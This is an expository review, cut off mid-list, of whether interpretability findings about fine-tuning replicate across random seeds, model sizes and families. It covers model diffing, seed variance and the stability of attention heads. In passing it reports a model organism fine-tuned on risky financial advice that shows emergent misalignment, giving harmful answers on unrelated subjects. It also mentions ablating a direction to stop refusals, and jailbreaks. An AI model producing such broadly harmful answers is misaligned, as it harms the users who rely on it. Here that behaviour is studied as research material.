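# How well interpretability findings about fine-tuning replicate across seeds, scales and model families

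## What a claim about fine-tuning says and when it counts as replicated

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset or reward. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to give models known peculiarities to study. Interpretability is the attempt to explain what a model does from its internal workings, rather than from its outputs alone. In a growing literature, researchers compare the internal workings of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it came from and report what the training changed. Many of these reports are based on one or a few trained models. Before anyone can determine whether a finding holds in another model, perhaps one trained again in the same way or one from another company, they must settle what the original claim was about.

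### How a fine-tuned model comes about

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its computations. Pretraining turns it into a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A model family, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Olmo, is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and training data.

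In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and becomes more likely to give the preferred one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Any of these methods can change all the weights. To save memory and compute, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can learn. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA at rank 16 to fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training 0.37% of its parameters.

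In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained a base model, then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. They released the checkpoint (the saved weights) from every stage, so others can inspect the whole sequence. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, while fine-tuning it took about nine days, which helps explain why researchers repeat fine-tuning more readily than pretraining.

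### Looking inside: a running example

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning on that dataset also causes emergent misalignment, meaning harmful answers on a wide range of subjects the training data didn't cover.

At each layer and each token position a model computes a vector of numbers, its activation there. Minder's team ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same web text, which had nothing to do with finance, and subtracted one activation from the other:

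δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They did this at the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the result at each position over 10,000 text samples. Each averaged difference is a direction, a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. They then steered the fine-tuned model, meaning they added a multiple of the direction to its activations as it generated text. When asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about high-growth stocks. In ablation, the reverse operation, researchers remove a direction or component to see what depended on it. Ablating the differences made the fine-tuned models do worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data.

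Comparing the internals of two models in this way is called model diffing. A model deliberately trained to show a known behaviour, like the reckless financial adviser here, is called a model organism.

The simplest method is subtraction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one matches a concept. In the running example, an SAE might express the difference as a short list of features that fire more strongly after fine-tuning, perhaps one for investment talk and one for recklessness. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a task. The usual example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between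 token positions) together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Dictionary methods can mislead even about a single model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a feature's direction may rotate during fine-tuning, and that these methods cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating any feature that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model as a hypothesis.

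### Three claims from one experiment

If the experiment on the financial-advice model is sound, it might support the claim that this model has a direction for speculative investing, or that fine-tuning on risky financial advice in this way produces such a direction. Someone might also conclude that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in language models generally.

In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a recipe A (the objective, data, settings and number of steps) turns a base model M₀ and a seed s into one checkpoint. The seed is the random number that fixes the order of the data and the initial values of any new weights. A claim about one model concerns a single checkpoint, and a claim about the recipe concerns what the checkpoints have in common as s varies. A claim about models in general must also hold when M₀ and A change.

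In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argue that conclusions drawn from one checkpoint of BERT, an early language model, apply to that artifact but may not hold for the procedure that made it. They pretrained 25 versions from different seeds so that others could check. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows two terms from psychology, "idiographic" for research that characterises one case and "nomothetic" for research that looks for general laws.

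An idiographic claim, meaning one about a particular model, does not need to be tested on a second seed. If an auditor shows that ablating some direction stops a model a company is about to deploy from refusing dangerous requests, the result is true of that model whatever happens in other runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that a science of AI should study training as well as finished models, but they grant that explaining one model's output is useful for product assurance and compliance.

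The auditor does need the right kind of evidence from the model at hand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusal, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions, but has not found *the* refusal mechanism or learned what happens under a novel jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals). More seeds would not supply the missing evidence, because a researcher could find the same correlation in fifty reruns and still not know whether any of the models uses the information.

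Claims that "SFT does" or "DPO leaves" something are about a training recipe, so they need evidence from repeated runs. A diff between a base model and one model fine-tuned from it includes every difference between them, including any due to the seed, and the seed's effect can be large. Chen and colleagues found that two SFT runs differing only in their seed were more than half as far from each other as either was from the base. A diff from a single run still describes that checkpoint well, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to SFT rather than the seed.

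General claims about fine-tuning need to be tested on a variety of models, and often on a variety of tasks as well. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions (post-training covers all the fine-tuning stages that produce an assistant). When the models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, post-training on average made their answers less sensitive to the difference. When they judged whether negated statements were true, post-training fixed poor answers from several of the base models. Testing only one of these tasks, even on all six models, would have suggested a general conclusion about post-training that the other task contradicts. The further finding that the change on the authorship task arose during SFT rests on only the two models with checkpoints from each stage.

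It is also not obvious which population of models a general claim covers. Trott notes that available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Biderman and colleagues point out that most work on "language models" studies models trained mainly on English. Testing three more similar families may therefore support a general claim less than one would expect from the number of families.

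### In what respect two models agree

A claim about more than one model needs a standard for deciding when two models have "the same" thing inside them. Matching components by label does not work, because the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. The third head in layer 4 of one model has no special relation to the third head in layer 4 of a second model trained the same way. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence along which two models may agree or differ, and the financial-advice model, trained twice, can illustrate most of them.

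Functional correspondence means that components do the same job, regardless of where they are in the model. For example, both runs have some direction that produces investment talk when a researcher adds it. Positional correspondence means that components are in the same place, either in absolute terms (layer 14 in both) or relative terms (halfway through the network). Developmental correspondence means that components develop at similar times, so the direction would become effective after a similar number of training steps in each run. Relational correspondence means that components interact with others in the same way. An induction head, for instance, depends on another head that tracks the previous token, so a researcher would look for the same pair in the second model. Configurational correspondence is geometric, meaning that the two directions point nearly the same way or the weights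 involved occupy the same region of weight space.

Agreement on one axis does not guarantee agreement on another. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token arise at about the same time across pretraining seeds, but not reliably in the same layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports a similar split for heads involved in resolving ambiguous words. Configurational agreement is especially hard to test across families because two models may have activation vectors of different lengths, and their directions then can't be compared until someone trains a mapping between them. Crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that learn one dictionary from two models at once, are one way to get such a mapping.

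Trott regards function as the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one, with agreement on the other axes adding confidence. This seems right, but a functional match is only as informative as the definition of the function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ablation or steering effect is consistent with several accounts of what a component computes, partly because the rest of the network can compensate for the disturbance. Two directions that both produce stock tips may do so through different computations.

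The same paper recommends searching for whatever stays constant across seeds and implementations, even if that means replacing individual components with a more abstract description. Biderman and colleagues similarly argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, because the neurons involved vary while the broader mechanism persists. But a sufficiently loose description will fit almost any pair of models, so a replication counts for more if the researchers fixed the axis and the level of detail before they looked at the second model.

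### Reproducing, rerunning and generalising

Researchers use "replicate" for several different exercises. Reproducing a result means running the same code on the same checkpoint. This tests little beyond the computation itself, but it can still fail. Chen and colleagues built graphs of which SAE features fire together and found that a rebuilt graph was identical only on the same type of GPU. Rebuilding on another type changed their measure by about as much as it differed between two seeds. Their earlier analysis had mixed GPU types and seemed to show an effect of DPO that depended on the length of training. They withdrew that interpretation after rebuilding the graphs on one type.

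Rerunning means repeating the recipe from the same base model with a new fine-tuning seed, then analysing the new checkpoint. How much a new seed varies depends on the training setup. In the same study, the LoRA runs used new starting weights for the added matrices and a new data order, whereas the GRPO runs, which trained all the parameters, shared their starting weights. GRPO also introduces randomness because the model learns from answers it samples during training.

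A finding generalises if it also holds for a new model size, model family or training recipe. The traces of narrow fine-tuning generalised well across sizes and families, as Minder and colleagues found them in four kinds of model organism built on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They generalised much less well across recipes, because mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The team therefore warns against treating narrowly trained model organisms as stand-ins for broader fine-tuning such as chat training.

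None of these tests can substitute for another. A finding that holds in four model families, with one run in each, may still vary between runs by an unknown amount. Failure to find the same result in a new family does not refute a claim made only about the original recipe.

### Where chance and choice enter

Sellam and colleagues count three sources of randomness in a measured result: the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the sample of test items. Interpretability findings have more, because they also depend on the tool used to analyze the trained model and often on another language model that acts as judge.

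| Source of variation | What differs | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Starting weights and data order of the base model | The Qwen base, pretrained again from scratch |
| Fine-tuning seed | Data order, and any new starting weights | A second run on the same financial advice |
| Recipe | Method, data, LoRA rank, learning rate, number of steps | Ordinary web text mixed in with the advice |
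| Analysis tool | Method, layer and token position; for an SAE, also its own seed and training data | Subtraction at the middle layer, or an SAE instead |
| Prompts | Texts on which researchers measure or steer | The 20 chat requests used for steering |
| Judge | The model or person that scores the outputs | A GPT-5 variant that decides which words relate to the training data |

The lower rows can matter as much as the upper ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs trained on pretraining text that generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. A researcher who used only the pretraining SAEs could easily conclude that fine-tuning had not changed refusal. The choice of judge can also affect the intervention itself. In the steering experiment, a language model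 also set the steering strength by searching for the strongest steering that still left the text coherent, so a more lenient judge would have produced a stronger intervention and perhaps a different result.

Researchers can average over seeds because seeds are random. They choose the recipe and the judge, however, and there is no obvious population of choices to sample from, so the best they can do is deliberately vary a few and report each result. Biderman and colleagues observe that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats details specific to one seed as noise. That works for a researcher who wants to know what SFT does, but the auditor of a deployed model may need to find a quirk of that one run. The auditor can disregard variation in seeds and recipes because the model is already fixed, but still has to ask whether the result would have been the same with another tool, other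 prompts or another judge.

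## How random seeds change the outcome of fine-tuning

Early measurements used BERT because it was small enough for researchers to fine-tune hundreds of times. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned its 340-million-parameter version 2,100 times on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Between runs, they changed only the seed that set the starting weights of a new 2,048-parameter final layer and the seed that set the order of the training examples. The standard deviation of scores was about 6 to 10 points out of 100 on the three tasks with small training sets, and 0.3 points on the fourth, which had 67,000 examples. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation.

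Many of the low scores came from runs that failed. On RTE, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, some runs went wrong partway through training and were about as accurate as a program that always gives the most common answer. Other runs learned the task well, so the average score was not typical of either group. Dodge and colleagues kept the best of hundreds of runs and, without changing the method, beat earlier RTE results for the same model by about 7 points.

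Some of the spread between runs comes from the test set, since two equally good models can score differently because each happens to get different items right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on one GLUE task. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. Without the variation due to the test set, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. Nearly all of the base model's variation was therefore measurement noise, but the large model's runs differed in quality.

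Runs with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently on other tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for the same kind of inference as RTE. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's standard test. The researchers then tested the models on questions that cannot be answered from word overlap alone, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

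According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the successful models used syntax and the others relied on something close to a count of shared words. Later work found that the two groups also occupied separate low-loss regions of weight space. A correct description of one model's strategy could therefore be wrong for many of the models fine-tuned with other seeds.

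All of these runs started from one pretrained BERT. Sellam and colleagues also varied pretraining, using their 25 separately pretrained versions. To measure gender bias, they trained a small classifier on top of each model to link pronouns to occupations, then correlated its association errors with real employment statistics. Accuracy hardly changed across pretraining seeds, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. To check that the classifiers did not cause this spread, they trained 25 more on each of five base models. The average correlation was 0.37 for pretraining seed 0 and 0.57 for seed 1, a statistically significant difference. Someone who studied only one of these checkpoints could have concluded that BERT was moderately or strongly biased, depending on the checkpoint.

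Sellam and colleagues also fine-tuned the 25 models on MNLI. On the ordinary test, two fine-tuned models gave the same answer 93.6% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 90.1% if they did not. On the harder items, where word overlap points to the wrong answer, agreement fell to 88.3% and 81.9%.

The effect of further training on bias varied less across seeds than the level of bias did. Continuing to pretrain each model on text with the gendered pronouns swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and the correlation fell for most seeds. In fine-tuning studies, a change relative to the base model may therefore replicate even when the base models differ.

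### Seeds in larger models and newer recipes

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder sequel SuperGLUE. They report standard deviations, which they call "variances" although their formula takes a square root, from 0.07 percentage points on QQP, a task about duplicate questions, to 18.22 on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, where accuracy averaged 69.6%. Three good runs near 84% and two collapsed ones near 47% would give almost exactly this mean and deviation, which suggests that runs either succeeded or failed outright, as Dodge's team saw.

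The study also compared the runs' individual answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy across the five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on about one question in twenty. Larger training sets were only weakly associated with smaller differences between seeds.

Seeds can matter just as much in a current model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used LoRA to teach a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks and uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters. After building five more training corpora to try to raise the model's accuracy, the researchers retrained one configuration with new seeds and nothing else changed. The results were as follows.

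| Seed | Mean accuracy | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. All three models reasoned in Greek almost always, but that score was at its ceiling and had little room to vary, so they regard the similar lengths as better evidence of stability. The share of answers in the wrong format varied more than anything else, which shows that behaviour can be noisy as well as accuracy.

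Three runs are also too few to estimate the noise well, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. One recipe effect was still detectable, a loss of 6.9 points from adding training data without reasoning traces. It is smaller than the gap between seeds, but it comes from comparing 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, gives a smaller example of how a single seed can mislead. With one seed, a 7-billion-parameter model's error fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. When the team repeated all four training-set sizes with three new seeds, the average error was between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size, so the apparent benefit of more data had come from the first seed.

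How much the seed matters depends on the training setup, including label noise and the learning rate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes Llama-2 runs on data with 40% of the labels flipped. Some seeds produced a model that coped with the noise, while others led to collapse. The paper's explanation is that this much noise puts training near a critical threshold. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for spotting unsafe prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, the two methods' standard deviations over 15 seeds differed fivefold. At the rates the researchers later selected, every LoRA run scored within a point of full fine-tuning's median.

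In some recipes, the seed makes little difference. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate items on a screen, all starting from the same SFT checkpoint. Their accuracies differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, even though the seed changed both the training prompts and their order. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six mathematics benchmarks, with somewhat larger differences on individual benchmarks. These results are reassuring about accuracy, but models that score alike on one test can still differ on another, as McCoy's team found with the 100 BERT models.

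### Two kinds of seed in a world of cities

Pretraining seeds appear to matter even less if the only measure is the loss, a model's error in predicting the next token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.007 to 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model, whether the starting weights, the data order or both varied. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tests whether models with nearly equal losses also respond similarly to fine-tuning.

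The experiment used a synthetic world small enough to pretrain 278 models on. It contains 5,175 real cities, which appear in the text only as identification numbers. The pretraining data consist of statements from seven geometric tasks, for example that the distance between city 6400 and city 8995 is 728. The text never gives the cities' coordinates, so each six-layer transformer has to build its own map from the relations between them. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order.

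Yang and Park fine-tuned the model on a new task: given two pairs of cities, state the signed angle between the lines joining each pair. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test mixed cities from the two regions, so a model could do well only if its internal map placed both regions in the same coordinate system. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing scores 0.06 and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park treated any score up to 0.205 as a failure to generalise.

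The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but generalisation scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 models, 216 failed to generalise and only 15 scored 0.30 or more. Most models did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they could combine regions. Models with lower pretraining losses generalised somewhat better on average, but only two of the 15 best models were among the 27 with the lowest losses. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same loss, and the models' scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

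A follow-up experiment compared the two kinds of seed by fine-tuning seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The models came from groups based on their scores in the original experiment.

| Original score of the pretrained model | Lowest of 14 reruns | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.30–0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0.205–0.30 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
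| 0.205–0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.205–0.30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Good base models stayed good and poor ones stayed poor. Only for the three borderline models could a new fine-tuning seed decide whether the result counted as generalisation. The share of the variation due to pretraining is

σ²(pretraining) / [σ²(pretraining) + σ²(fine-tuning)],

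where each σ is the standard deviation due to that kind of seed. It came to 89.9%. This is probably too high as a general estimate, because Yang and Park had picked the seven models to cover the whole range. They therefore repeated the comparison with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each. The standard deviations were 0.036 for pretraining and 0.021 for fine-tuning, which puts the pretraining share at about 74%.

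Even this figure depends on the setup. Here the fine-tuning seed controlled only the order of the data, because full fine-tuning added no new weights. LoRA, or a new final layer like the one in Dodge's experiments, would add random starting weights and might increase fine-tuning's share.

Yang and Park crossed the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. This suggests that the outcome depends on how starting weights and data order interact, though they pretrained each combination only once.

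### Moving a representation between models

Yang and Park suspected that the internal map a model forms in pretraining determines how well it generalises later. They first tested this by giving the model an accurate map. They used a learned linear function to turn each city's true coordinates into a vector, and added that vector to the model's activations wherever the city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Generalisation rose from 0.17 to 0.90. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a consistent vector for the wrong location. Generalisation stayed at 0.17, so a fixed vector for each city did not help without the correct geometry.

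This experiment used a separate implementation with somewhat different tasks and settings, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with those of the 278 models. It shows that a correct map is sufficient, but not that the ordinary models differed because of their maps, since none of them were given external coordinates.

Distillation, which trains one model to match another, comes closer to that question. Yang and Park took a model that generalised well as the teacher and a poor one as the recipient. They continued pretraining the recipient on ordinary text while penalising the distance between the two models' activations at layer 5:

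L = ‖h₅(recipient) − h₅(teacher)‖²

They then fine-tuned each recipient with this penalty still in place. The two recipients scored 0.28 and 0.27, compared with under 0.10 after plain fine-tuning. In the comparison condition, the recipients learned to match the teacher's next-token predictions instead of its activations. Their agreement with the teacher on the most likely token rose from 81% to 83–84%, but both scored only 0.07 after fine-tuning. The teacher and recipient had behaved much alike from the start, so copying the teacher's behaviour could transfer little.

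Distillation also worked on models whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised, and fine-tuning on the missing relations did not help. Distilling a representation from a teacher trained on both regions together raised one of these models to 0.32.

Distillation had only a partial effect, however. The recipients scored 0.28, well below the teacher, and lost most of their gain if Yang and Park removed the penalty during fine-tuning. Tests with many teachers revealed a more serious complication. Across 274 teachers, the recipient's score correlated well (r = 0.70) with the teacher's score under regularised fine-tuning, in which a penalty limits how fast the model's own layer-5 activations can change. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the recipients' gains did not track the teachers' scores after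 plain fine-tuning (r = −0.21).

Yang and Park's explanation is that plain fine-tuning also reshapes the representation, by different amounts in different models. This is plausible, but it means that the representation best explains what a model can learn when fine-tuning barely changes that representation. The original range from 0.07 to 0.50 came from plain fine-tuning, so some of it may have other causes. Yang and Park also do not know which property makes a representation good, and simple geometric summaries barely correlated with the outcome.

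### The repeat in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the distillation in Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. The PolyPythias collection includes ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country of each city. It also included questions about which country 240 of the people lived in, and the test used the same question for the other 160. To answer the test questions, a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

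After plain fine-tuning with one seed, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. Distilling a strong model's layer-10 activations into the worst of the smaller models raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that kept the model close to its own original activations reached 0.26. Every distilled run scored higher than every control run.

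At 410 million parameters, Yang and Park tested distillation with two teachers, two recipients and several layers and penalty strengths. It beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations in the deepest layers they tested, but added little at layer 16 of the model's 24. They found the settings that worked only after an earlier trial, at layers 8 and 12 with stronger penalties, did no better than the control. The result therefore depended on the choice of layer and strength.

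The Pythia experiment shows that pretrained representations in real language models can differ in ways that affect later learning. It does not repeat the comparison between the two kinds of seed, because the ranges across the ten models came from a single fine-tuning seed. It also has the same complication as the city world, because Yang and Park chose the larger teachers by their scores under regularised fine-tuning. Under plain fine-tuning, one of these teachers reached only 0.30, no better than the weakest recipient.

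### What reruns from one base model leave out

A researcher who wants to know whether a fine-tuning result is robust usually downloads one base model and fine-tunes it several times. Such reruns suit a claim about that base model, but for any wider claim they leave the pretraining seed unsampled. The average of n such reruns differs from the average over all possible pretraining runs with variance

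σ²(pretraining) + σ²(fine-tuning)/n.

More reruns reduce only the fine-tuning term. With the figures from Yang and Park's random sample, going from one rerun to ten reduces the standard deviation from 0.042 to 0.037, and no number of reruns would bring it below 0.036. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limit in its seed statistics for the last stage of a training pipeline, which depend on a shared starting checkpoint and so do not measure variation across the whole pipeline.

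The same problem affects claims about internal changes. In the city world, models that generalised poorly changed more during fine-tuning (r = −0.40 between total weight change and generalisation), mainly in the layers up to the one that held the map. The best models changed only 5% to 15% less than typical ones in those layers. Still, if a researcher compared one base model with its fine-tuned versions, their estimate of how much the recipe changes a model would partly reflect the pretraining seed. Reruns from the same base could agree closely without revealing the seed's influence.

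It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. The city models are tiny, and Yang and Park designed the task so that only a model with a unified map would pass. Ordinary text relates people, places and ideas in many overlapping ways, which may leave less room for two pretraining runs to form different representations. Yang and Park say they do not know whether their result holds for pretraining at a larger scale.

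The evidence from larger models is indirect. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases such as the framing effect. Fine-tuned models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than those with the same instruction data. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as pretraining seed, so the experiment cannot show how two pretraining runs of the same model would compare.

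The 74% share may not hold in other settings either. McCoy's team found large differences between fine-tuning runs from a single base model, as did Kirouane and Petrocheilos, so studies that sample pretraining seeds would still need to repeat fine-tuning. Repeating pretraining is rarely possible for a model as large as Olmo 3, so the size of the pretraining effect in such models is unknown. Assuming that it is small would be a mistake, especially for behaviour outside the fine-tuning data, where the separately pretrained BERT models disagreed most.

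## Which internal components recur across seeds and model sizes

A fine-tuned model inherits its layers and attention heads from its base model. If a study reports that fine-tuning strengthened a particular head, the finding can carry over to another base model only if that model has a corresponding head. Fine-tuning runs that share a base model all start with the same heads, so the experiments below compare separately pretrained models or follow one model through pretraining, and they don't measure the effects of fine-tuning.

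Most of these studies use the Pythia model family. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) extended it to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints from each run.

### When a head appears, and where

Previous-token heads attend from each token to the one just before it. They are simple and useful to almost any language model, so if they did not recur there would be little hope for more elaborate components. Trott scored each head by the average share of its attention that goes to the preceding token,

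R = [1/(n − 1)] · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it in a sentence of n tokens. The test covered nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints.

The runs developed in much the same way. The highest score in each model rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. On average, the curves of two seeds correlated at 0.99 if the models were the same size and at 0.95 if the sizes differed. Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. The correlations slightly overstate the agreement, since any two curves that start low and end high will correlate. But the onset in the fitted curve also falls within a fairly narrow window, between steps 512 and 2,000.

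The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads showed only a weak tendency to peak in the middle layers. When Trott scored heads relative to how much they attend to the current token, the findings about position changed but those about timing did not.

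*Start Making Sense(s)* reports the same pattern for more specialised heads. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that the lamb is meat, so the researchers looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated". In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A claim that this head is in layer 3 would therefore be wrong for about half of these models, even though they also have a head that attends in this way.

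The heads were more general in the larger model. In the main 14-million-parameter release, one of the two key heads mostly attended to whatever came immediately before the noun. Given "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of". Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the informative word when it was further away or was a verb. Ablating the key heads did about 30 times more damage in the smaller model, perhaps because heads in the larger one have overlapping functions. The researchers ran these ablations on only one model of each size, and Trott ran none, so neither study shows that matching heads have the same causal role across seeds.

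### How closely heads match

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well attention heads of any type in one model can be matched to heads in another. They pretrained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds per configuration, or five for the 12-layer models.

For each head h, they recorded its attention pattern on 100 prompts and compared it with every head in the same layer of a second model. They kept the best match and averaged over all the other models:

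S(h) = [1/(N − 1)] · Σₙ maxⱼ c(h, j, n).

N is the number of models, and c(h, j, n) is the cosine similarity between the pattern of head h and the pattern of head j in model n, averaged over the prompts. A score of 1 means every other model has a head with an identical pattern.

In an eight-layer model, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the later layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered the scores. Allowing heads to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads moving to a different layer explain little of the drop in the middle layers.

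Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads will usually have some similarity, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, which makes a good match easier to find. Some of the dip in the middle layers therefore reflects how distinctive the heads there are. The dip is still a problem for fine-tuning research, because distinctive heads are the ones a study would be most likely to name. Unstable heads also seemed to matter more to the model's predictions in deeper layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

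The choice of optimiser also affected how stable the heads were. Bali's team trained matching sets of models with Adam and AdamW. AdamW includes a form of weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. It made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two base models with the same architecture and similar benchmark scores may therefore differ in how typical their heads are because they were trained with different optimisers, a detail few fine-tuning studies would think to report.

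The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. How much more is hard to say, because the researchers measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is on a different scale from the measure they used for the heads. CKA compares how similar inputs are to one another in one model with how similar they are in another, and it ignores any rotation of the activation space. Two models can therefore score high even if a concept has a different direction in each, so a high score does not show that a steering vector would transfer between them.

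### The same algorithm in different heads

The best evidence that a mechanism can outlast its parts comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. One of their tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia, the circuit for this works roughly as follows:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
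2. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, which turns later attention away from "John".
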